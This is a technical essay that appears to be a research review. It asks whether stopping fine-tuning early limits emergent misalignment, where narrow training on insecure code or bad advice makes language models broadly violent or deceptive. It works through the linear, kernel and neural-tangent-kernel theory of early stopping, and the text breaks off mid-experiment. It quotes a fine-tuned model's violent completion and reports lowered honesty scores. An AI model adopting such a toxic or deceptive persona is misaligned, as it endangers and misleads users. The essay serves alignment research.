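# Early stopping as implicit regularization against unwanted behavioural generalization

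## How narrow fine-tuning changes broad behaviour, and the case for stopping early

Early stopping means ending a model's training before the training loss (the error that training reduces) reaches its minimum. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) traces the idea to applied mathematics in the 1970s and to neural networks in the late 1980s. Early stopping is a standard example of implicit regularization, a preference for some solutions over others that comes from the training procedure and not from a penalty in the loss. It is usually used to keep a model from fitting the noise in its data.

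Early stopping may also limit unwanted changes in the behaviour of large language models. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour on prompts unlike the training prompts (the off-task change), and in some experiments that behaviour becomes violent or deceitful. If the off-task change grows with training, stopping sooner should reduce it. Skipping fine-tuning would avoid it entirely, so the interesting claim is that training can stop late enough for the model to learn the task but early enough to avoid most of the off-task change, and that the mathematics of early stopping explains why.

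### The vocabulary of training

A language model is a function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given some text, it outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers train it in two phases, and *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes both for a general reader. In pre-training, the model learns to predict how books, news articles, code and forum threads continue. In post-training, developers adjust it on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" to make the Assistant's replies helpful, accurate and harmless. Fine-tuning is any further training of a trained model on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Most of the experiments below start with a finished assistant and fine-tune it further on a single task.

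The loss measures how badly the model predicts the answers in the training set. For each token of an answer, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, and about 0.69 if it was 0.5. Gradient descent calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss and makes that change. Each such update is a training step, and the learning rate sets its size. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set.

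In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, for example, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained on 5,400 coding examples for one epoch, with 128 examples per step, which makes 43 steps. Every five steps they saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model at that point in training, so that they could test it later. With four examples per step, the same epoch would take 1,350 steps. "Stopped at step 20" therefore means very little without knowing the batch size and the learning rate.

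Most of these experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a correction to each chosen weight matrix, built as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a correction of rank 32 (the setting in Schreiber and Goldstein's runs) has about 262,000 trainable numbers instead of nearly 17 million. The rank restricts the correction's form but not its size, which still depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, so LoRA is no substitute for early stopping.

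### Emergent misalignment

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model with 671 billion weights, on secure code and, separately, on code with security holes. They then had both versions complete the sentence "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The version tuned on secure code wrote "end the friendship". The version tuned on insecure code wrote "track them down and confront them with a gun" and went on to describe making the person beg before shooting them, although nothing in the fine-tuning data concerned betrayal or guns.

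Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful or deceptive behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of flawed or harmful examples. Betley and colleagues discovered it in OpenAI's GPT-4o, and other groups have since produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and several other kinds of data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter definition. Fine-tuning must cause the increase in bad behaviour, both the prompt and the harmful content must lie outside the training domain, and the increase must not simply result from the model becoming less competent. A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice therefore doesn't qualify just because it gives more bad medical advice, since that is what it was trained to do.

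That definition requires a control. Any fine-tuning can do some damage, so Schreiber and Goldstein count emergent misalignment only where the insecure-code model scores significantly worse than its secure-code counterpart. For twelve of their thirteen datasets, Domingues and colleagues also train a second model on the same prompts with good answers, and bad behaviour barely rises in these controls. Without such care, the count can be badly wrong. In *we need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, Hao and Andrews (2026) fine-tuned a small model on ordinary, benign datasets and still measured emergent misalignment with the usual evaluation. They argue that this evaluation counts responses that are not emergent.

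Standard evaluations can also miss real changes. Domingues and colleagues found that fine-tuning on insecure code produced an average misalignment rate of 0.00 across their eight models on the eight questions that most studies use, although the same models had shifted measurably towards discriminatory answers. The effect also varies widely between models, with scores from 0.001 to 0.565 on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst attainable behaviour), though part of the highest score may reflect lost competence.

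### Overfitting, forgetting and a change of character

Three different things can go wrong in fine-tuning, and "the model trained too long" could describe any of them.

The classical reason to stop early is overfitting, in which the model fits accidents of its particular training examples and so does worse on new examples of the same task. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (Sun and Raskutti, 2026) reports that practitioners typically fine-tune for two to five epochs, because longer training brings diminishing returns and may raise this risk. But overfitting describes emergent misalignment poorly. The fine-tuning runs on code described above last one epoch, so the model sees each example once and has little opportunity to memorize it. A model could also write insecure code perfectly on new coding requests, with no overfitting,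 and still threaten people in conversation. "Overtrained" in Schreiber and Goldstein's title refers to training that continues after the model has more or less mastered the task.

Forgetting is harder to rule out. Post-training taught the model to refuse dangerous requests and to be decent, and new training may overwrite some of that. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) points out that the result could then resemble patterns left over from pre-training. If forgetting were the whole explanation, a model with no safety training to lose should not change much. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, tested this with a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which had never learned to refuse harmful requests. After fine-tuning on incorrect advice, it became about as broadly misaligned as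 the safety-trained version.

A model can also keep refusing harmful requests while its other behaviour gets worse. In Schreiber and Goldstein's replication on GPT-4o, the insecure-code model refused 98.1% of harmful requests, compared with 99.0% for the secure-code model, but its accuracy on a deception test was 26.9%, compared with 50.0%. I don't think this entirely rules out forgetting as an explanation, because a helpful-only model has still learned to be a pleasant assistant and could forget that.

 

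The remaining possibility is that the model acquires a new general character that shows up even on prompts that never ask for harm. The gun completion looks like an example of this, and most of the proposed explanations are meant to account for it.

### Why would a narrow task change so much?

Researchers have not settled why narrow fine-tuning changes broad behaviour. In the best-known account, a model learns during pre-training to represent many kinds of people, because it has to predict novels, speeches and forum arguments. Post-training then picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues propose a rule of thumb that further training makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give the trained answer to that prompt. Someone who slips vulnerabilities into a stranger's code, for example, is probably malicious, or at least not a conscientious helper.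 The rule also fits a finding they cite, that training on the same code no longer produces broad misalignment if the user's prompt asks for insecure code, since giving people what they asked for doesn't suggest malice.

Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into a large number of features, few of them active at once. From 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity on the test prompts had risen most after fine-tuning on bad data, and added each one to the original model. Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest, the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, and several of the others respond to sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona feature made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models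 behave better.

Their explanation of how this happens matters a good deal for early stopping. A toxic persona makes bad advice more probable, so strengthening the persona lowers the training loss. Gradient descent therefore strengthens it, along with the rest of the persona's behaviour. On this account, the broad change is one of the ways the model learns the task.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, suspect that fine-tuning on insecure code also weakens a model's ability to keep characters distinct, which can happen alongside a shift towards a dark character. They asked models to answer a moral questionnaire while playing 100 different people, ten times per question. GPT-4o originally gave the most extreme ratings 19% of the time, compared with 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code and 48% after fine-tuning on secure code. Repeated answers by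 the same character also became less stable, with no detectable loss on a general knowledge test. This interpretation calls for some caution, because the stability measure fell by 75% on average after insecure code but also by 60% after secure code, so most of that loss comes from fine-tuning as such.

A third group of researchers explains the spread of misalignment as ordinary generalization. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the effects of harmful training spread mainly to prompts that the original model already represents as similar to the training data. When they changed the format of datasets but kept the content, for instance by turning bad medical advice into functions that return the advice, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. They also tested whether different misaligned models share one "evil" direction in their internal activity.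 Removing a medical-advice model's own direction cut its misalignment rate from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the direction taken from an insecure-code model raised the rate to 15.28%, which is hard to reconcile with a single shared direction.

Other work supports this. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* reports that misalignment appears more readily when training and test prompts share a similar functional structure. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, find that the features of misalignment-inducing data lie unusually close to features of harmful behaviour, so an update to the former plausibly affects the latter too. This finding is also consistent with a persona account, since a persona may just be how a cluster of neighbouring harmful features appears in the model's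 behaviour.

These accounts overlap, but some fit the theory of early stopping better than others. That theory is strongest for kernel models, in which a fixed function, the kernel, determines how far training on one input moves the output on another. Generalization to similar prompts fits well because it nearly describes a kernel. A persona can also fit, if it amounts to a fixed feature that many prompts share. Decay of the model's internal representations fits worst, because the kernel itself would then change during training.

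### The argument for stopping early

The case for early stopping as a safeguard has four premises:

1. Gradient descent that stops early acts like a penalty on distance from the starting model.
2. Fine-tuning a language model is close enough to training a kernel model for this to carry over.
3. The model learns the task before it undergoes the broad change.
4. Developers can find a good stopping point in practice.

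Therefore stopping early limits the broad change, and does so at an acceptable cost to the task.

The argument calls early stopping "regularization" because it acts like a penalty on distance from the starting model. Without that penalty, a stopped model might have moved far from its start while learning little. Ali and colleagues prove the result for least-squares regression in the limit of very small steps. The stopped solution exactly minimizes the training error plus a quadratic penalty on the distance from the start, so no other solution with the same training error has a smaller penalty. The penalty weakens as training goes on, and it weights movement most heavily in directions along which the training data hardly vary.

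The argument needs the kernel premise to extend the penalty from linear regression to a large network, and to infer similar behaviour on unrelated prompts from closeness to the starting model. In a kernel model, a limit on the distance from the starting weights also limits how far any given output can move. In a general network, a small change to the weights could, in principle, change some behaviour drastically. Sun and Raskutti prove that a network with the attention layers of a language model behaves almost linearly around its pretrained weights, provided that it is very wide, the learning rate is very small and the task is regression. Real fine-tuning, however, trains networks of finite width to predict tokens. Sun and Raskutti also set out to explain why a few epochs are enough to learn the target task, and their guarantee concerns error on that task, not behaviour on unrelated prompts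 such as a question about betrayal.

Even a perfect penalty would be useless if it held back the task and the broad change equally. The order in which the model learns them therefore matters, and I think it matters more in practice than anything else on the list.

If the model learns to give bad advice by adopting a toxic persona, as Wang and colleagues suggest, it could easily acquire the skill and the persona together, leaving no checkpoint that has only the skill. Schreiber and Goldstein report that models in their insecure-code runs usually learn the task before becoming misaligned. However, Zhang and colleagues find that misalignment mostly rises as training loss falls, and none of the learning-rate schedules they tried produced a clearly better-aligned run at a similar loss. Both results can be true, because loss can keep falling after a model has effectively mastered the task.

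The last premise is that developers can locate the harmless interval between the model learning the task and its character changing. The training loss does not mark where that interval ends. Schreiber and Goldstein look for a safe checkpoint, the latest one at which tests find no significant off-task harm compared with a control model. This requires a control model and saved checkpoints, which OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not give them for GPT-4o. It also requires a sensitive test, since almost any checkpoint will pass a small or badly chosen set of questions.

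The premises can fail separately. If the model learns the task before the broad change appears, and developers can tell when to stop, early stopping works even if language models are nothing like kernel models, though the theory would not explain why. The penalty and the kernel approximation could also both hold to high accuracy in a run where the task and the broad change appear at the same step. Preserving the model's character would then require stopping before the model has learned the task.

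## Why stopping early acts like a penalty in linear and kernel models

The case for early stopping starts from the premise that a stopped model ends up roughly where a penalty on distance from its starting point would have put it. A few lines of algebra prove this for least-squares regression. The same algebra shows that the protection is uneven, because the model learns almost immediately any change that the training data strongly support.

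### Least squares, one direction at a time

A linear model predicts a number by multiplying each feature of an input by a weight and adding up the results. Least-squares training adjusts the weights to minimize the average squared difference between predictions and training labels. Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, so a continuous time t replaces the step count.

Features usually overlap, so changing one weight changes the best value of the others. Let X be the matrix of training inputs, with one row for each of the n examples. The matrix XᵀX/n has perpendicular eigenvectors, each with an eigenvalue λ that measures how strongly the inputs extend along it. Using these eigenvectors as coordinates for the weights splits training into separate one-dimensional problems.

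In any one direction, let b be the distance the model has moved from its starting point, and b̂ the distance it would have to move to fit the training data as well as possible. The slope of the loss is λ(b − b̂), and gradient flow moves against the slope:

db/dt = λ(b̂ − b)

The gap shrinks at a rate proportional to its size, so after time t a fraction exp(−λt) of the original gap remains and the model has fitted the other 1 − exp(−λt). Where λ is zero, the model never moves.

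Ridge regression reaches a similar result with an explicit penalty. It trains to convergence, but minimizes the squared error plus μ times the squared distance from the starting point. At the minimum, the slopes of these two terms cancel, so λ(b − b̂) + μb = 0, and the share of b̂ fitted is λ/(λ + μ).

Setting μ = 1/t makes the ridge share λt/(1 + λt), so both shares depend only on the product λt. Both are close to λt when λt is small and approach 1 when it is large. They aren't equal in between, and Ali and colleagues note that no conversion from t to μ would make them equal for every eigenvalue at once.

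Suppose the data have two eigen-directions, with eigenvalues 1 and 0.1:

| Time t | Matching penalty μ | Fast direction (λ = 1), stopping | Fast direction, ridge | Slow direction (λ = 0.1), stopping | Slow direction, ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.950 | 0.750 | 0.259 | 0.231 |
| 30 | 0.033 | 1.000 | 0.968 | 0.950 | 0.750 |

At t = 3, the stopped model has learned 95% of the fast pattern and about a quarter of the slow one. By t = 30, it has learned 95% of the slow one too. A direction with eigenvalue λ takes a time of about 3/λ to reach 95%, so a direction with a tenth of the eigenvalue takes ten times as long. Stopping also separates the two patterns more sharply than ridge. At t = 3, it fits far more of the fast pattern than ridge does, but only slightly more of the slow one.

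Ridge penalizes movement equally in every direction. Ali and colleagues derive the penalty that exactly reproduces the stopped solution, and its strength, λ/(exp(λt) − 1), varies by direction. At t = 3 it is 0.052 in the fast direction and 0.286 in the slow one, compared with 0.333 in both for ridge. Early stopping can therefore fairly be described as a penalty on distance from the start in slow directions, but it gives the fast direction almost no protection, even this early in training.

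### From gradient flow to training steps

Real training takes steps of finite size. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova, 2024) derives the exact training path for any sequence of learning rates and any data. Each step multiplies the remaining gap in a direction by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate at that step. When the steps are small, the product of these factors is close to exp(−λt), where t is the sum of the learning rates so far.

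For instance, thirty steps at a learning rate of 0.1 add up to t = 3. They fit 0.958 of the fast direction and 0.260 of the slow one, close to the values for gradient flow. If the learning rate is so large that the weights overshoot their target, the equivalent penalty can become negative.

*Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) checks the theory in a small experiment. It estimates the implicit penalty from a least-squares model stopped at step 500, then trains with that penalty added explicitly to the loss. The resulting weights match those of the stopped model.

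The penalty that matches a given training time depends on the optimizer. Many optimizers use momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Wang, Zhou and Fu (2022), in *The Implicit Regularization of Momentum Gradient Descent with Early Stopping*, expand the solution around the start of training and get a matching penalty of 2/t², compared with 1/t for plain gradient descent. Doubling the training time therefore cuts the penalty to a quarter rather than a half.

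### How good is a stopped model compared with ridge?

Similar formulas don't guarantee similar accuracy, so Ali and colleagues compare the two methods by their risk, the expected squared error of the learned weights. They allow any inputs but assume that the labels come from a true linear function plus random noise with mean zero, the same variance for every example and no correlation between examples. The risk of gradient flow started from zero is then at most 1.6862 times the risk of ridge with μ = 1/t, at every time t and for every true linear function.

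The proof treats each direction separately and splits its risk into bias, from signal the model has not yet learned, and variance, from noise it has already fitted. With x = λt, early stopping leaves a fraction exp(−x) of the signal unlearned, which is never more than the 1/(1 + x) that ridge leaves. But early stopping can fit more noise, up to 1.2985 times the fraction that ridge fits. The ratio is largest near x = 1.8, where early stopping fits about 0.83 and ridge about 0.64. Variance grows with the square of the fraction fitted, so the constant in the theorem is 1.2985 squared, up to rounding.

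The same bound holds for predictions on the training inputs. For new inputs, Ali and colleagues prove it only on average over true functions with no preferred direction, and they say it is unclear whether it holds in general. In their simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 features, the match was much closer than the theorem guarantees, with a worst ratio of 1.2164 along the whole path. When they paired solutions by the size of the weights instead of by time, the worst ratio fell to 1.0050. The distance a model has moved therefore seems to be a better guide to its effective penalty than how long it has trained.

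When both methods are tuned optimally, the average risk of early stopping is between 1 and 1.2147 times that of ridge. The two-eigenvalue example suggests why stopping does slightly worse. Suppose the true function favours no direction and the noise is such that the best ridge penalty is 0.05. Ridge then leaves 1/21 of the fast direction and 1/3 of the slow one unfitted, which is optimal for both. Gradient descent would have to stop at t = 3.0 to match ridge in the fast direction and at t = 11.0 to match it in the slow one, but the same stopping time applies to both. *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for large problems, where optimally stopped gradient descent equals the best ridge solution only in degenerate cases.

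Ridge has this advantage because the true function is assumed to have no preferred direction. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption, but makes others about the input distribution and the signal-to-noise ratio. It proves that the error of stopped gradient descent on new inputs is at most a constant times that of ridge, though the constant can exceed 1.69. It also proves that on some problems the error of stopped gradient descent falls much faster than that of ridge as the data grow. This largely settles the question that Ali and colleagues left open, and supports treating early stopping as a method in its own right, at least for linear regression with noisy labels.

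### Losses other than squared error

Language models train on the negative logarithm of a probability, so a result for squared error alone would be of limited use. Paik, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis*, prove a rougher result that covers any loss that is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys) and smooth. Let f be the loss, θ₀ the starting weights and θ_T the weights after T steps at a sufficiently small learning rate η. Then for any other set of weights z:

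f(θ_T) − f(z) ≤ (‖θ₀ − z‖² − ‖θ_T − z‖²) / (2ηT)

The proof tracks the squared distance from the current iterate to z. Each step reduces this by at least 2η times the amount by which the final loss exceeds the loss at z. If z has the higher loss, the squared distance may grow, but by at most 2η times the difference in loss. Summing over the steps cancels the intermediate distances and leaves only the first and last.

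The inequality holds for any z, so it gives almost exactly what the first premise requires. If z fits the training data at least as well as the stopped model θ_T, the left side is zero or positive, so θ_T must be at least as close to z as θ₀ was. It follows that θ_T is at most twice as far from the starting model θ₀ as z is. This bound is weaker than the exact result for least squares, but it rules out a stopped model that has moved far from the start while learning little.

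Paik and colleagues also compare the stopped model with an explicitly penalized one. With μ = 1/(ηT), the stopped model's loss plus μ/4 times its squared distance from the start is no higher than the lowest value any model can achieve for loss plus μ times squared distance. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) bounds how much the stopped and penalized solutions differ in length and angle for a linear classifier. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* cites a version of this result for all smooth convex problems, in which the angle between the solutions is at most 45 degrees and the ratio of their lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415.

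These results apply to linear models because their log-probability loss is convex. The loss of a deep network is not convex in its weights, so the argument for deep networks still depends on the kernel premise.

### Kernel models and a rule for when to stop

A kernel model can fit curved functions with the same mathematics as a linear model. Its prediction on a new input is a weighted sum of the kernel's values between that input and each training example. The matrix of kernel values between training examples, divided by n, replaces XᵀX/n. Its eigen-directions are patterns of labels across the training set, and under gradient flow the model again fits a share 1 − exp(−λt) of each. If an off-task prompt has a kernel value of zero with every training example, training doesn't change the model's output on that prompt.

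Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2013), in *Early stopping and non-parametric regression*, studied when to stop training in this setting. They assumed that each label is the value of a true function f* plus noise that averages zero and has typical size σ, and that the kernel can represent f*. In a simple demonstration with 100 noisy observations of a V-shaped function, the error of the fit against f* reached its minimum within about 20 steps, then rose as the model began to fit the noise.

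Their rule needs a measure of how much noise the model could have absorbed by a given time. For this they use the local Rademacher complexity. In general, Rademacher complexity measures how well the functions in a class can match random coin flips, and the local version considers only functions within a certain distance of a reference function. For a kernel with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on, at radius ε, it is the square root of

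(1/n) × the sum of min(λᵢ, ε²)

Raskutti and colleagues set ε² to 1/t, where t is the sum of the learning rates so far. Multiplying the expression by t turns each term into min(λᵢt, 1), so the sum becomes an approximate count of the directions the model has fitted. A direction counts as a fraction until t reaches 1/λᵢ, and as 1 after that. In the two-eigenvalue example, the count is 1.3 at t = 3 and 2 at t = 30.

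The stopping rule balances this count against the signal still unlearned. The noise absorbed by time t is roughly σ² times the count, divided by n, and it grows during training. The remaining bias is at most about 0.37/t, which shrinks. Training stops just before the noise term exceeds about 0.034/t. Until then, the guaranteed upper bound on the error keeps falling, and afterwards the noise puts a rising lower bound on the expected error.

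Training should therefore stop earlier when there is more noise and later when there is more data. The eigenvalues affect the stopping time through the count. If only m of them are above zero, the count can't exceed m, and the stopping time is roughly proportional to n/(mσ²). If they fall off as 1/k², as they do for one common smoothness kernel, training keeps adding directions to the count, and the stopping time grows only as (n/σ²) to the power 2/3. Doubling the noise variance would then shorten training by a factor of about 1.6. The slower the eigenvalues decay, the more directions are available to fit noise, and the sooner training should stop.

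The rule uses all the data for training, while the usual alternative sets some examples aside and stops when the error on them rises. In simulations with 10,000 trials per sample size, the rule beat a method that held out half the data when there were more than 50 examples in total. However, it requires the right kernel and an estimate of the noise, and Raskutti and colleagues acknowledge that held-out data might be more robust if the assumed kernel is wrong. Sun and Raskutti's later analysis of fine-tuning builds on the same kernel matrix but starts from pretrained weights instead of zero.

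### When stopping early does not help

Sonthalia and colleagues identify two cases in linear regression where stopping early gains nothing, even with noisy labels. They assume that the difference between the starting and best weights is random and favours no direction, which is convenient for the mathematics but doubtful for a pretrained language model.

The first case is a learning rate that falls too quickly. If the learning rates add up to a finite total, t has an upper limit, and the schedule may in effect stop training before the harm from fitting noise outweighs the benefit of further training. Sonthalia and colleagues tested six schedules on features from 1,000 images of handwritten digits, with artificial labels. Stopping early helped with most of them, but not with one in which the learning rate shrank by 1.75% at every step.

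The second case is a ridge penalty at or above the level that would be optimal for a fully trained model. Training to the end is then best. In the same experiments, a penalty at half that level reduced the benefit of stopping early, and a penalty at 1.5 times that level removed it. Early stopping and an explicit penalty have much the same effect here, so a developer who already uses the right amount of one gains little by adding the other.

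A kernel can also have a built-in penalty. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, study a classification problem in which some labels follow a simple linear rule and the rest are random. The linear part of the kernel lets the model learn the rule, and the nonlinear parts let it memorize the random labels. The nonlinear parts also affect predictions on new inputs just as a ridge penalty would, even after the model fits every training label. If they are strong enough relative to the linear part, stopping early cannot improve accuracy. For one kernel in the paper, stopping early does not help until more than about 26% of the labels are random, and beyond that it mostly gains a few tenths of a percentage point.

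Boncoraglio and Zdeborová began by training neural networks to classify images of 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with correct labels, plus 1,400 cars with random labels. Small or shallow networks got worse at telling cats from dogs as they memorized the cars. Larger, deeper networks did best after they had memorized every car, and stopping early had no visible benefit. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová say their kernel theory shows how this can happen, but not how deep networks come to behave this way. The result weakens the textbook reason for stopping large models early, but it concerns accuracy on the training task, so the effect on unrelated behaviour remains an open question.

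### Harmful examples are not noise

The theorems about risk measure error against f*, the function that produced the labels, usually on inputs like the training inputs. They cover random noise in the labels but not consistently harmful training data. If every answer in a medical dataset is bad in the same way, then f* itself gives bad advice, and the model with the lowest risk is the one that gives bad advice most reliably. There is also little noise to fit, and as σ approaches zero, the stopping rule of Raskutti and colleagues lets training continue indefinitely.

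Sonthalia and colleagues allow the test inputs to differ from the training inputs, which seems closer to asking a code-tuned model about betrayal. But they still measure error against the best linear predictor of the training labels, so a model that extends the harmful pattern to new topics has a low error if that predictor does the same.

This objection does not apply to the results without a noise term. The fitted share 1 − exp(−λt), the exact penalty for least squares and the inequality of Paik and colleagues hold whatever the labels contain, and they limit how far the weights move. In a linear model, the output on any input, including one unlike anything in the training set, can change by at most that distance times the length of the input's feature vector.

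How much early stopping protects against the broad change depends on which direction that change lies along. In the two-eigenvalue example, if the task lies along the fast direction and the broad change along the slow one, stopping at t = 3 gives 95% of the task and 26% of the broad change. If both lie along the same direction, a model that has learned 95% of the task has also learned 95% of the broad change.

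## When a fine-tuned language model behaves like a kernel model

Eigen-directions exist only for models that are linear in their weights, as kernel models are. A language model is not linear in its weights, because it computes its output through dozens of layers and the effect of changing one weight depends on the values of the others. But any smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough distance, and fine-tuning usually moves the weights much less than pre-training did. The kernel premise is that fine-tuning moves them little enough for the linear approximation to hold.

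### From weights to a kernel

Let θ₀ be the pretrained weights and f(x; θ) one of the model's outputs on a prompt x, such as the score it gives a particular next token. The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how fast that output changes as each weight changes. Linearizing the network means replacing it with a straight-line approximation around θ₀:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

This is a linear model with one feature for every weight, and a prompt's features are the entries of its gradient.

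A step of gradient descent on a training prompt x′ moves the weights along ∇f(x′; θ₀). The output on x then moves in proportion to the inner product of the two gradients:

k(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced and named this function. Suppose that in a toy model with three weights, a coding prompt has the gradient (2, 1, 0) and a question about betrayal has the gradient (0, 1, 3). The kernel value is 1 between the two prompts and 5 between the coding prompt and itself. Training that raises the coding output by 5 units therefore raises the betrayal output by 1, because both outputs depend on the second weight.

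The same reasoning predicts a whole training run. Assume squared error and infinitely small steps, and let r be the list of initial errors on the n training prompts, each one the target minus the pretrained model's output. Let K be the matrix of kernel values between training prompts, and k(x, X) the row of kernel values between x and each training prompt, both divided by n. The remaining errors e shrink at the rate Ke, so at time t they equal exp(−tK)r. Meanwhile, the output on x moves at the rate k(x, X)e. Adding up that movement from the start of training to time t gives the off-task change:

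f_t(x) − f₀(x) = k(x, X) K⁻¹ (I − exp(−tK)) r

Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, derive the same formula for linearized networks.

It is easiest to read from right to left:

- r is what the model has to learn. If the pretrained model already gave the trained answers, r would be zero and no output would change on any prompt.
- I − exp(−tK) keeps the part of r that the model has fitted by time t, which is the familiar share 1 − exp(−λt) in each eigen-direction.
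- K⁻¹ converts that progress into the total pull that each training example has exerted on the weights. It divides by the eigenvalue, because a pattern that the training gradients barely support takes a lot of pulling to fit.
- k(x, X) carries each example's pull over to the prompt x.

The stopping time appears only in the second of these factors. The choice of training data affects all four.

In the earlier example with eigenvalues 1 and 0.1, suppose the initial error is 1 in each pattern and x has a kernel overlap of 0.1 with each.

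| Time t | Fast pattern learned | Slow pattern learned | Off-task change from fast | Off-task change from slow | Total off-task change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.950 | 0.259 | 0.095 | 0.259 | 0.354 |
| 30 | 1.000 | 0.950 | 0.100 | 0.950 | 1.050 |
| No stopping | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.100 | 1.000 | 1.100 |

Stopping at t = 3 fits 95% of the fast pattern but produces only 32% of the eventual off-task change. The slow pattern eventually contributes ten times as much to that change as the fast one, because the weights have to move further to fit it. If x overlapped only with the fast pattern, stopping at t = 3 would prevent almost none of the change. The two overlaps can also have opposite signs, and then the output on x may move one way early in training and the other way later.

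Language models train on log-probabilities rather than squared errors, so the time factor has no simple closed form. But Lee and colleagues' linearization holds for any loss. An example's error is now the gap between the target (1 for the correct token, 0 for the others) and the model's current probability. k(x, X) still determines how much of each correction carries over to x.

### What the proofs assume

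Jacot and colleagues prove that, for random starting weights, the kernel stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers. In this limit, each neuron's activity changes by a vanishing amount, but the combined changes are enough for the network to learn. For finite networks, Lee and colleagues prove that below a threshold learning rate the training path stays within a distance of order 1/√width of the linearized path. When they trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 images of digits for about 131,000 steps, the kernel's relative change was roughly proportional to 1/width.

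Sun and Raskutti extend the theory to fine-tuning, which starts from pretrained weights instead of random ones, and to the attention layers in language models, which combine information from different tokens. They first show that pre-training leaves the weights within a distance of order 1/√width of their random start. Fine-tuning then moves them a similarly short distance, so they stay in the region around the random start where the kernel is stable.

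The proof requires a large width, a regression task, a learning rate inversely proportional to the width, and a kernel that can express the difference between the pretrained function and the target function. Sun and Raskutti divide attention scores by the width rather than by its square root, the usual choice, and leave out positional encoding, which gives a model information about word order.

Under these assumptions, the error of the linear approximation shrinks roughly as 1/√width. At the theoretical stopping time, the mean squared error against the target function is at most of order 1/√n for n training examples, so quadrupling the data halves the bound. If the kernel's kth eigenvalue falls as 1/k^(2β), the bound on the expected error improves to order n^(−2β/(2β+1)), so tasks with a larger β should need fewer examples.

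Their error bound also has a term for the kernel's accumulated drift, which can only grow during training. This favours stopping early even when the labels contain no noise, which partly answers the objection that harmful examples are not noise. However, a looser bound doesn't mean the model gets worse.

The weakest step is the claim that a language model's weights hardly move from their random initialization during pre-training. This is hard to believe, because the model acquires most of its knowledge and useful features at this stage. The theorem holds for networks wide enough and learning rates small enough to make the claim true, but real models are probably outside that range.

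Sun and Raskutti tested the prediction about eigenvalues on GPT-Neo-1.3B, an open model with 1.3 billion weights. For each of six tasks, they computed the kernel on 100 examples, estimated β, and then fine-tuned the model on training sets of different sizes. Among the classification tasks, β was 0.62 for the sentiment of Amazon reviews, 0.55 for detecting paraphrases and 0.51 for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The model learned them in that order, fastest first, as predicted, and came close to its best accuracy on Amazon reviews with fewer than 500 examples. The three regression tasks, in which the model scores how similar or related two sentences are, also followed the predicted order, although their β values (0.60, 0.58 and 0.54) are close together.

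This evidence is encouraging but indirect. Sentiment may be easier to learn than entailment for many reasons, and a correct ranking does not show that the kernel stayed fixed. The experiment also did not measure behaviour on unrelated prompts.

A second GPT-Neo experiment provides more direct evidence about linearity. In a linear model, adding the weight changes from two fine-tuning runs also adds their effects on every output. Sun and Raskutti combined pairs of runs this way, and the resulting models performed well on both tasks. However, their explanation assumes that the two tasks have no kernel overlap, so neither run affects the model's outputs on the other's prompts. Emergent misalignment could not occur under that assumption.

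### Testing the approximation directly

In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) measured how closely real fine-tuning behaves like a kernel model. They used RoBERTa-base, a model with 125 million weights that fills in missing words, and 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per class. The model did each task by filling in a blank. To classify the sentiment of a review, for instance, it chose between "great" and "terrible".

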